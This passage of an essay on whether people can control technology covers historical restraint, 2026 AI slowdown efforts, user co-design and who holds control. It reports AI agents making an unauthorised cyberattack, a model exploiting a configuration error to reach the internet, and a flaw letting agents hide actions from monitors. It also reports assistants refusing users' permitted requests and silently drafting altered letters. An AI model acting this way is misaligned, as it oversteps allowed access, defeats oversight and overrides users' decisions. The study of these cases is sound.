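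But the dilemma doesn't imply that control is impossible at either stage. People who act early may hold back something valuable, and how much harder it is to act late depends on what they have to change. Congress acted decades late on boilers, but owners could still use thicker boiler walls and safety valves on the kind of boat they already ran. Replacing the boats with railways would have been harder. People can also ease the dilemma, for example by trying a technology in a few places first or by keeping an alternative in use to switch to.

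### Technologies that people held back

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects historical cases relevant to both problems. The group looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them.

Nuclear power is good evidence that whole countries can refuse a technology. Italy held a referendum on it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), 70 to 80 percent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions, and Italy had shut its four plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called this a terrible mistake and began planning new reactors. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Italians voted again, and 94 percent rejected the plan. France, which had the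 same technology available, was by then getting most of its electricity from reactors.

The United States all but stopped building nuclear reactors without ever voting to do so. Its regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that builders normally learn to make things more cheaply by making more of them. American builders were making so few reactors that costs stayed high, and the increasing returns that can spread a technology instead helped hold this one back.

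Americans largely stopped building reactors, but AI Impacts could not determine whether anti-nuclear activists intended this or whether it followed from regulators' incentives. If nobody intended it, the outcome was not under anyone's control. Italy is a better example of control, because voters there twice got the result they voted for.

Refusing a technology can also be a mistake. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated gain from avoiding nuclear waste and accidents was $0.2 billion a year. If these estimates are even roughly right, Germany gave up a valuable technology, which makes it harder to claim that countries give up only technologies that were not worth much to them.

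Geoengineering is an example of early restraint. A companion study with the same main title, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), deals mainly with one form of it, spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion a year and bring benefits roughly a thousand times larger by mid-century. No country has tried it. Most climate scientists oppose it, which makes research hard to fund, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. Researchers tried to run two outdoor experiments with such particles between 2010 and early 2023, but neither went ahead.

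Part of this restraint has already failed. Until 2006 scientists observed a taboo on publishing papers about geoengineering, and only one or two appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prestigious scientist and journal editor, broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. The taboo had depended on everyone observing it, so one person with enough standing could end it.

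The restraint on experiments has lasted longer, but it may be weakening too. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) counted a handful of small outdoor experiments across all of geoengineering. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the Stratosphere*, published by a campaign group, reports that public funding grew significantly in 2025, led by a £57 million research fund from a British government agency.

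The case also shows a drawback of acting early. Opponents of the experiments object that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, and AI Impacts replies that this is because opponents have blocked even small experiments. The opponents answer that experiments lead to larger ones and eventually to use. Both points seem right to some extent. Stopping research keeps a technology easy to stop, but it also prevents people from learning whether stopping it was the right decision.

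Restraint failed much more seriously with biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned them and then ran a large secret programme to develop them. AI Impacts mentions Soviet research as its best example of a government doing something widely regarded as unethical because it expects to get away with it. The warning that others will not stop was correct in this case. The convention had no inspection system, so other countries had no reliable way to detect the programme, whereas an Italian government could hardly have built a power station in secret.

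These cases show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds, because AI Impacts went looking for examples of it. AI Impacts also cautions that the benefits of nuclear power or geoengineering would have been spread over the public, so it's not clear that any one company or government could have gained enough to be strongly tempted. It expects the profits from AI to be easier to capture. It also notes that a half-built reactor is easy to recognise, whereas a data centre training a powerful AI system may look much like one updating a search engine.

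### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

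The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. This is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma, since developing the tools early lets people wait for better evidence before deciding whether to use them, though it would not help much if the evidence came only after the tools had stopped working.

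Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he was worried about AI systems speeding up the development of their successors and about the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators continuing access to their work, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek cooperation with authoritarian states where they can.

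Amodei accepts part of the competitive argument. He wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, so he wants to slow development rather than abandon it. His proposals suit companies that would rather slow down together but don't trust one another. Evaluators inside each company could build some of that trust.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. Endorsing a slower pace is easy, though, and the labs had not yet agreed on how much to slow down or how anyone would check.

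Alberto, a commentator on the AI industry, reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected the proposed slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's development of AI. Alberto guessed that the slowdown would not happen. He may be right, but Trump's refusal is poor evidence that nobody could slow AI down, because he was asked to use a power he has and decided not to.

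### Two pauses and what they covered

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and announced this on October 23, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

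The pause seems to have done some good, because OpenAI's agents found previously unknown weaknesses. But outsiders had to take much of this on trust. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

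Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and related work. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the lost time. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

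Anthropic's delay is better evidence than OpenAI's that a company can choose to slow down, because no accident forced it. But nobody outside Anthropic can say when training would otherwise have begun, so the length of the delay is hard to measure. The company had also sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, which gave it reason to care about how its decisions looked. Development continued elsewhere, and Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #196* notes that OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November.

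An agreement to slow AI development would need a way to measure its speed, and OpenAI has proposed one. Mowshowitz reports that the company published figures on how its models' perplexity after pre-training had improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. This gives companies a number to compare, but they also improve their models after pre-training, so a limit on perplexity alone could leave much of their progress unrestricted.

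The AI governance researcher Maas distinguishes restraint that an actor chooses alone, restraint that several actors coordinate, and restraint that outsiders impose. Both companies chose their pauses alone, deciding when to stop, what would count as safe enough and when to start again. The pauses gave them some control over their own training, at least for a few weeks, but gave the public none, because the companies could end them whenever they liked.

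In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner, but AI Impacts reports that none took place until regulators had approved several vaccines by other means. It suggests that one reason is that the boards and regulators who approve research take the blame if volunteers are harmed but get little credit if a trial saves lives. This makes them cautious, perhaps far too cautious. A company deciding whether to pause its own AI training has the opposite incentive, because it bears the losses from waiting but shares the benefits with everyone else.

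Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough. In his November essay he proposed federal laws that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and let a regulator block the release of a model that was too dangerous. UA.News quotes him as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster because, he argued, the risks depend heavily on the choices of builders and societies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is reasonable, but it concerns how much good choices can achieve and doesn't support the claim that choices make no difference.

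Even a strict American law would not stop other countries from developing AI. Italians could keep nuclear plants out of Italy, as they had voted to do, without any other country's agreement. But people who fear that one powerful AI system could do harm across the world need other governments to stop development too, and a way to verify that they have. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to make this possible, which they say do not exist yet.

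## Users as co-designers

Someone who can neither refuse nor stop a technology may still be able to change it. This contradicts Premise 3, which is that users cannot alter the technologies they receive. The philosopher Don Ihde used the term "designer fallacy" for the related assumption that designers determine what their creations are for.

Users do many things that might count as altering a technology. Oudshoorn and Pinch (2003), in *How Users and Non-Users Matter*, introduce a collection of essays on how users consume, modify, domesticate, design, reconfigure and resist technologies. Four activities matter most for testing the premise, and a washing machine is enough to show how they differ:

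- Choosing among settings. An owner can pick a cool wash instead of a hot one, but she cannot pick a programme that the maker left out.
- Unplanned use. She can dye her curtains in the machine. This changes what the machine is for in her house, although it still fills, heats and spins exactly as before.
- Modification. If she knows how, she can rewire the timer to get a longer soak. Her machine now does something new, but everyone else's stays the same.
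- Taking part in design. She can help to settle what the next model does, which changes every copy the maker sells. For this she needs the maker's agreement, or some way of forcing it.

If premise 3 means that users can do none of these things, it is false. It is more plausible if it means that users cannot change anything important. Whether that is true depends on what users have managed to change and who could have stopped them.

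### The car in the farmyard

Many rural Americans at first tried to keep cars out. *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (Kline and Pinch, 1996) recounts that early cars frightened horses and ran over chickens, and that their drivers were mostly wealthy city people. Some counties in West Virginia and Pennsylvania banned cars. In 1909, farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped thirteen cars. The opposition faded as makers brought out cheaper cars that could handle rutted roads, and farmers started to buy them. By 1920, 30 percent of farm households owned a car, compared with 24 percent of other households.

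Some early car owners on farms also used their cars as engines for other machines. In 1903 George Schmidt, a Kansas farmer, explained in the *Rural New Yorker* how to block up the back axle and run a belt from one of the wheels to a corn sheller, a saw or a pump. Other farmers ran hay balers, cider presses and washing machines this way, and one rancher used a Cadillac to shear his sheep. In 1915 a man in Maine was using his car for so many jobs that the tax assessors could not decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or agricultural machinery.

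Most manufacturers disliked this. When the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven of them about it in 1906, six firmly opposed it, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential gear. The magazine then advised its readers to buy a separate petrol engine, a product it regularly advertised. Several farmers wrote in that their cars had done the work without trouble. In 1919 the magazine changed its advice and recommended kits that took power safely from the crankshaft or the rear axle, which it was by then also advertising. Ford was friendlier. Its magazines published stories of farmers sawing wood and even ploughing with the Model T, which suited its advertising of the model as "the universal car".

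Farmers clearly controlled what their own cars did, but their effect on car design is harder to establish. The basic layout, with a front engine and rear-wheel drive, had settled by 1909, and the farmers' belts and jacks did not change it. Kline and Pinch argue from the timing that car makers, farm-equipment firms and accessory companies were responding to farmers when they introduced products that helped with these jobs or replaced the converted car. This seems likely for the kits, which would have had no other purpose. It is less certain for tractors, because farmers had used steam engines before they had cars, and firms could have seen the demand for a better source of power without the example of converted cars.

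"The user" could also mean several people with unequal power over the same machine. Kline and Pinch found only one woman who had adapted a car for farm work herself, an independent farmer who used hers to pull a hay rake in 1918. In a photograph from about 1930, a Kansas farmer has jacked up a Model T to drive a washing machine, and his daughter is doing the washing. A woman from Indiana recalled that her father let nobody else touch the family's car, so she had almost no chance to alter it.

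Driving could change a woman's day but leave her duties the same. In 1919 a man in Ohio described a farm woman who left dinner in an insulated cooker, drove 41 miles to see her daughter in Cleveland, shopped there, and got home in time to put supper on the table. He was praising the car, but Kline and Pinch take his story as a clue to why cars did not give farm women more leisure, since she used the time she saved to do more work.

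Kline (2002), in *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity*, argues that farm people also helped to shape electrification, through what he calls "transformative resistance". Many opposed the American government's rural electrification programme before the Second World War. Many also bought fewer appliances than the programme's promoters wanted, or used them in ways the promoters had not prescribed.

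### How Minitel became a place to talk

The French network Teletel is a harder test of what users can do, because a farmer could convert a car alone, but the users of a network depend on whoever runs it. Teletel let people call up pages of text from distant computers. In the late 1970s the French government wanted to prepare the public for an economy built on information, and to give its telephone industry something to make once everyone had a telephone. Feenberg's *From Information to Communication* describes how the state telephone company gave away millions of terminals called Minitels, each a small screen and keyboard connected to the telephone line, officially to provide an electronic telephone directory. It delivered the first 4,000 in 1981 and more than five million within ten years. Users of Britain's earlier system, Prestel, had to buy an expensive decoder for their televisions,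 and it had only 76,000 subscribers after five years.

The French consulted the directory regularly but made little use of the other information. The heaviest users wanted to talk to each other. In the first trial, at Vélizy, users took a message service meant for sending comments to the project team and used it for general discussion. In 1982 hackers did much the same with the technical-support facility of an information service called Grétel. Grétel's operators resisted feebly, perhaps only for show, then adopted the invention and made a fortune from it.

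Other companies followed, and many of their services offered erotic conversation under pseudonyms. In the summer of 1985, hundreds of thousands of people switching between messaging services overloaded the national data network, cutting off banks and government agencies. By 1987 messaging made up 40 percent of the hours households spent on the system, although only a minority of users took part. People also found more serious uses for it, such as in 1986, when students coordinated a national strike through the messaging service of the newspaper *Libération*.

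The Minitel terminal was badly suited to conversation. Its designers gave the first version an alphabetical keypad so that it wouldn't look like a typewriter. Typists and non-typists both disliked this, and the designers eventually switched to a standard layout, but the keys were still too clumsy for touch-typing. One Minitel also couldn't connect directly to another, because the designers had built it to consult a central computer. Users got round the keyboard by inventing abbreviations and slang, and small firms wrote programs that let a central computer handle conversations among many people at once. Later the telephone company created its own messaging service and planned to offer it to everyone with a Minitel. Within about a decade, the hackers' improvisation had become part of the official design.

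Ordinary people did override the planners' intentions, as Feenberg concludes, but other people's decisions had made this possible. Newspaper publishers, who feared for their advertising revenue and their independence, had fought government control of the information services. After the socialists came to power in 1981, the telephone company could offer only the directory, and anyone with a publisher's licence could connect a computer and run a service. The designers had also considered labelling the function keys "City" and "Street" for the directory, but chose general names such as "Guide" and "Back" that would work with any service.

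The telephone company also had a financial reason to tolerate the chatter. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* describes the company's payment system, Kiosk, which collected money from users, paid the service providers and kept a share, so the company earned money from every hour of flirtation. It could have acted differently. *The Teletel/Minitel System in France*, written in the mid-1980s, notes that the state telecommunications agency could approve or reject the private services on Kiosk. Messaging might not have spread so far if it had cost the agency money.

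The users' influence on Minitel also lasted only as long as the network did. According to the review journal Inference, annual connection time fell from 90 million hours in 1993 to 20 million in 2005, and the network closed in June 2012. By then most people had evidently found something they preferred. But anyone who still wanted to use Minitel had no way to keep the network running, whereas a farmer could keep shelling corn with a Model T as long as he could find parts.

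### Patients and the rules of a trial

Feenberg treats AIDS patients' campaign for access to experimental drugs as another case of users changing a technical system. Unlike drivers and telephone subscribers, who could start using a device differently without asking anyone, patients who want an experimental drug usually need someone else to admit them to a trial. Access to medical experiments had been severely restricted, out of what Feenberg calls paternalistic concern for patients' welfare. But for people with a disease doctors could not cure, a trial was one of the few forms of care medicine could offer.

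The patients succeeded in opening up access, which Feenberg attributes to social networks that had already mobilised around gay rights when doctors first diagnosed the disease. A patient acting alone could refuse to cooperate with a doctor, but thousands acting together could put political pressure on the people who made the rules.

Feenberg says that the patients "hacked" the medical system, as users had hacked Minitel. But Grétel's hackers changed the service first and won over its operators afterwards, while the patients had to win over the people in charge before they could get what they wanted. The patients also changed the rules of access to drugs, not the drugs themselves. Their influence over who could try a treatment mattered a great deal to them, but it could not make an ineffective drug work or give them or their doctors control over the disease. Wider access can even make it harder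 to find out whether a drug works, if patients who can get it elsewhere have less reason to join a trial in which some people receive a different treatment.

Some people want users to have a say much earlier. An opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that the debate about a technology should come before its development, and that designers should work in teams with the intended users and stop controlling the process. One of its models is participatory budgeting, which began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and lets residents help decide how to spend public money. The piece offers no evidence that this approach would produce better technologies.

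Minitel suggests a problem with the proposal. French households in 1978 would probably not have asked for anonymous chat, because they discovered they wanted it by using the terminals. An early debate would have suited AIDS patients better, because they knew what they wanted from the start. When people don't yet know what they want, it may help more to let some of them use an early version, as at Vélizy, and then change the design based on how they use it.

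### What users can change in an AI system

A farmer could see how a belt and a wheel worked, but it is much harder to see how an AI system produces a picture or a paragraph. People who use an AI system through a company's website can also usually change only what the company allows.

*A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 papers on AI systems that work with people on artistic tasks such as drawing, writing and music. It sorted the systems by how much control users had over the AI's contributions. In 28 papers, users had no control, so they could not alter or remove anything the AI had added. In one such system, a person and an AI took turns drawing lines, and neither could erase any. In 16 papers, users had limited control. A writing system might offer five directions for a story and require the writer to pick one. In the other 18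 papers, users had full control and could change or delete whatever the AI contributed.

These figures do not show how much control people have over AI now, since the papers date from 2015 to 2023. Some of the systems also limited users' control deliberately. Musicians who improvise together cannot delete each other's notes, and an AI whose every note they could delete would be less like a partner. "Full control" covers only the finished work, so a songwriter may be able to reject every line the AI suggests and still have no say in how it comes up with the next one.

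Participants in these studies often wanted more control, and some would have accepted a less expressive tool to get it. Singh and colleagues also cite research by Legaspi and others, which found that people who perceive more control over a process are more confident about its outcome and more likely to regard themselves as its author. But people can perceive control they do not have, so someone may feel like the author of a story that did not turn out the way she wanted.

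Suppose a user wants a sad ending to her story and the AI offers her five happy ones. Choosing among them gives her some influence over the story but not control, even if she enjoys choosing. If one of the five were the sad ending she had in mind, a single click would give her control of how the story ends. Control therefore depends on whether the user can get the outcome she prefers, not on how many settings she has or how much she adjusts them.

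### Changing one's mind with an assistant

AI assistants can now take account of long conversations and remember earlier ones. This makes them more useful, but an assistant that has learned what a person wants may be slower to adjust when that changes. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public complaints about this problem. In one case, a user asked an assistant for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the other images the user had tried to make that day, pointed out that there had already been several "final" attempts, and refused to help further.

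To test this more systematically, Yang had six AI models advise a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. Over ten rounds of conversation, the executive either defended the decision, wavered about it or came to regret it. The executive then asked for a message that went against the conversation, such as an offer to reinstate Alex after defending the removal. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of 45. In most of its other runs, Claude asked the executive to explain or reconsider before it would write anything.

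When Yang gave the requests to five of the models without any earlier conversation, the models wrote all 130 messages, so the requests themselves did not explain why models sometimes failed to write the message after a long conversation. Of the 197 messages the models did write after a long conversation, 71 contained changes the executive had not asked for. Most of these changes softened the message without reversing the decision.

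Some of this behaviour is defensible, because the simulated executive gave no reason for the reversal and a good human adviser might well have asked for one. But to leave the decision with the user, the system has to write the letter after asking, rather than withhold it until the user gives a satisfactory answer.

Yang then ran an experiment to study how such behaviour affects people. Each of the 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an AI assistant on a letter supporting it. After another investor pulled out, the participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to draft a letter cancelling the investment. Yang had written all the assistant's responses in advance.

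In one group of 60, the assistant drafted the cancellation letter, and 53 people sent it. In another group of 60, it drafted a letter that only suspended the investment, and did not mention the change. In this group, 52 people sent a letter, but 45 of them sent the suspension letter and only 7 cancelled. In four other groups, the assistant openly questioned the decision or asked whether the participant would like to hear its opinion first. The open objections made people less likely to send a letter (between 47 and 61 percent did), but everyone who sent one cancelled the investment, as they had said they would.

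The participants who received the altered letter could see all of it and could have corrected it. Anyone who asked for it to announce the withdrawal got a proper cancellation letter, while anyone who asked only for a change of tone or wording got a tidier version of the suspension letter. Making such changes may have left participants feeling more responsible for the letter, but it did not restore the decision they had asked for.

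It is not clear how many of the 45 lost control in this way. After sending the letter, 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment and 11 said they still wanted to cancel it. Because Yang did not ask them earlier, the 34 may include both people who noticed the change and agreed with it and people who missed it and adjusted their views later. Some would probably have changed their minds anyway, because 26 of the 60 people whose assistant obeyed also ended up preferring suspension. The 11 are the clearest cases, and they make up a little under a fifth of their whole group.

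The people who received the altered letter also did not feel that the assistant was working against them. On average, they rated it no more likely to question their decision or try to change their minds than people whose assistant had obeyed rated theirs. This makes silent changes worse than open refusals, because a user who is refused knows there is something to overcome.

The experiment covered a single scenario with no real money at stake, and participants could not edit the letter themselves. People might read more carefully before sending a letter about their own savings. The result therefore shows that an assistant can change what people do without seeming to question or persuade them, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Later models may also behave differently from the six in the other test.

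Sometimes an assistant should follow the earlier instruction. In another report that Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn how to structure a project first told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for it, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The assistant had held the programmer to a deliberate plan, whereas the participants in the investment experiment had never asked the assistant to do that.

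### Selected successes

A sceptic could accept all these cases but fairly object that researchers chose them because users made a difference in them. The survey *The Social Construction of Technology* describes the approach that Kline and Pinch adopted as "agency-centered", and researchers who set out to find agency will probably find some. Trevor Pinch also helped to write the studies of bicycles and cars and the introduction on users, so these works are not independent of each other.

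The cases are weak evidence of how common such users are. In interviews, members of 7 out of 23 farm families in New York remembered that they or their neighbours had used a car as a hay rake, a pickup truck or a source of power. The practice was evidently not rare, but the sample is tiny and counting the neighbours inflates the figure. One interviewee, 88-year-old Winfred Arnold, said that his neighbours had done it but that he could afford proper engines. People often leave a device as it is because they are satisfied with it or have something better, so a low rate of modification would not by itself show that users are powerless.

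The telephone had a similar history to Minitel's. Telephone companies once promoted it mainly as an aid to business and resisted its use for socialising. In 1909 an official complained that many subscribers were using it for "entertainment, diversion, social intercourse". By the 1930s Americans took chatting by telephone for granted.

The sceptic is right that most users accept what they are given. Most people with a Minitel did not take part in messaging, and most people in Yang's experiment sent whatever letter the assistant gave them. Whoever chooses the default therefore has a large influence on what happens, especially if users don't realise that anyone chose it. But this does not support premise 3 as it stands, since people who accept a default may be able to change it.

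A few active users can still change what everyone else receives, if others copy them. A farmer with a belt and a jack adapted one car, but the kits on sale by 1919 made this easier for farmers with less mechanical skill. The hackers' invention at Grétel spread because companies saw they could make money from it. An improvement that nobody can profit from, or that the manufacturer can block, may never spread beyond the person who made it.

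### When influence amounts to control

Users control what a technology does for them when they can tell what it is doing, can get the result they prefer, and can keep getting it. A farmer who shelled corn with his car met all three conditions. He could see whether the corn was coming off the cob and adjust the belt if it wasn't. Manufacturers who disapproved could do little except advise him to stop, because they had already sold him the car.

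The people who received the altered letter had a way to get the cancellation they had asked for, but some may not have realised they needed to use it. A plain statement that the letter suspended the investment might have helped them, but more settings would not have. Minitel's users knew what they were getting and liked it, but they could keep it only while the network stayed open.

It is becoming harder for users to keep a technology working the way they want as more technologies depend on a continuing connection to their supplier. In 1906 a manufacturer who wanted farmers to stop jacking up their cars could write to the *Rural New Yorker*, but a company that runs an AI assistant on its own computers can change it overnight for everyone, including users who had finally got it to do what they wanted.

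## Who holds the control that users lose

When a company changes its AI assistant overnight, users lose control of how the assistant behaves, but the company does not. People who find that a device no longer does what they want often conclude that the technology is in control, but there are at least three other possibilities. Other people may have the control that the users lost. It may be divided within an organisation or a market so that no member can control the result, although somebody with authority over the members could reorganise the work. Or nobody may have control at any level.

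### A locked thermostat in Colorado

On a Tuesday in the summer of 2022, when it was about 90°F (32°C) outside, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada, Colorado. The thermostat displayed a message about an "energy emergency" and stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). He could normally override such messages. According to Denver7's local television report *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, the electricity company Xcel Energy had locked the smart thermostats of 22,000 customers for hours. Some customers said their homes had reached 88°F (31°C).

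All of them had enrolled in a programme called AC Rewards. Xcel gave customers a $100 credit for joining and another $25 a year, and in return they agreed to give up some control of their air conditioning. Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, told Denver7 that the programme was voluntary. He said the emergency was caused by an unexpected outage in Pueblo, combined with the heat and heavy use of air conditioners. He also said this was the first time in six years that customers had been unable to override their thermostats.

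The radio station KNSI put the programme's total enrolment at roughly 45,600, so the lock affected about half the members. Boston 25 News gave the total membership as 22,000, probably confusing it with the number locked out. Fewer than 2 percent of Xcel's 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado were locked out.

Technology made the lock possible, but the control that customers lost went to Xcel. The thermostats worked that afternoon as they did on any other day, except that Xcel chose the target temperature and decided when the lock began and ended. One of its executives defended the lock as something the company was entitled to impose.

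It is less clear how much the customers had agreed to. Talarico said he did not know Xcel could lock the thermostat and had not signed up to lose this much control. He may have accepted terms that allowed it without understanding them, especially as customers had been able to override their thermostats for six years. A customer who sells the right to adjust her air conditioning on a few hot days exercises user agency only if she knows she is selling it; otherwise she has simply lost it. Xcel still had a serious reason for the lock, since a company that runs too short of electricity may have to cut off some customers' power entirely, leaving them without air conditioning.

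The philosopher Steven Umbrello, in *Sociotechnical Infrastructures of Dominion*, uses the case to show how easily someone can co-opt a seemingly banal technology to control people. "Co-opt" is the wrong word, because the programme existed to let Xcel reduce the use of air conditioning. But Umbrello is right that Xcel could not have done this to customers with old-fashioned thermostats. Once Xcel could adjust thermostats remotely, its customers could override them only as long as Xcel allowed it.

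### Robert Moses's low bridges

Xcel could undo its decision within hours, but a decision built into concrete lasts much longer. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) argued that technical things can embody specific forms of power and authority. His best-known example concerns Robert Moses, who oversaw the building of roads, parks and bridges in and around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. Some 200 low bridges cross the parkways on Long Island. Winner claimed that Moses specified their height to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport. If so, the bridges kept excluding people because of his prejudice long after he had lost his power, and most drivers who passed under them would not have noticed.

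Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Caro relied on interviews with two people. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, told Caro that Moses had ordered bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled measuring one of the bridges and finding only eleven feet of clearance at the kerb.

The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, challenged this history. He found that American parkways already prohibited buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles, apparently with one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, so Moses could hardly have let buses onto his parkways even if he had wanted to. Civil engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal and served little purpose. People without cars could also reach Long Island's beaches on ordinary roads alongside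 the parkways or by the railway, which had served the island since 1877. As far as Joerges could tell, the only evidence of Moses's intention was Caro's two interviews, conducted decades later.

Koppelman's measurements could show how low the bridges were, but not why they were low. Joerges still calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel". A veto or a fare can exclude people at least as effectively as a low bridge. Moses vetoed a branch railway line to Jones Beach, and in 1951 he acknowledged in a report to the mayor that an 80-cent fare was driving low-income families away from the city's best beaches to overcrowded Coney Island.

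Joerges concludes that the power of built things lies in who has the right to use and control them, not in their shape. The Colorado thermostats support him, because the same device served either the customer or Xcel, depending on who had the right to set it. But he underrates the effect of shape. A legislature can quickly repeal a ban on buses, but a bridge with eleven feet of clearance will still stop a twelve-foot bus. Even if Moses was only following the usual rule, his bridges made that rule much harder to change.

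Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper responded to the essay, and Joerges replied in *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999) that he had not set out to disprove Winner's account. Much of the original essay is about how freely scholars alter the story when they retell it, and Umbrello still tells the story as fact.

Whether Winner or Joerges is right, people decided who could use the parkways. Winner attributes the decision to Moses, while Joerges's account also includes the officials across the country who had barred buses from such roads. But Winner also wrote, in a passage that Joerges quotes, that in the most important examples the "technological deck" favours certain interests without anyone clearly having intended it.

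### Many hands and no control

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a sound business. An analyst wrote the program that scores applicants, a manager chose the minimum score, and a clerk entered the figures and passed on the answer. The analyst never meets the applicants, and the manager sees only monthly totals, so neither notices the mistake they could correct. The clerk can see that the answer is wrong but has no authority to change it. None of the three controlled the result, though all of them influenced it. The applicant may hear that "the computer said no", and it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. But the bank's directors could restore control quite easily, for example by letting the clerk refer doubtful cases to the manager.

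Tasks are divided even more finely in a market, where the participants don't share an employer. The stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 is a well-documented example. Staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it together. The SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* reports that major share indices, already down more than 4 percent that afternoon, suddenly fell a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast.

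At 2:32 p.m. a large trader had begun to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion in total. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have sold them as a single block, handed the sale to a broker or managed it personally. The trader instead used a program that sold contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price.

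Linking sales to volume is a sensible precaution if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. It didn't mean that on that afternoon, because high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell very quickly, were passing the same contracts back and forth. The official report called this a "hot-potato" effect. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's figures for the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 p.m., when these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

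Because the program counted every resale as volume, it could sell faster even when the number of real buyers had not grown. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, for example, the program's sales target for the next minute would be 1,800. If traders then resold the same contracts until the count reached 60,000, the target would rise to 5,400.

According to passages of the report quoted by Mother Jones (2010), the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., and their price had fallen by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. FOW reports that orders to buy the contract had fallen from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. The trouble spread to individual shares, where firms that normally fill small investors' orders with their own money sent some of those orders to the exchanges instead. This was prudent for each firm but made prices fall faster.

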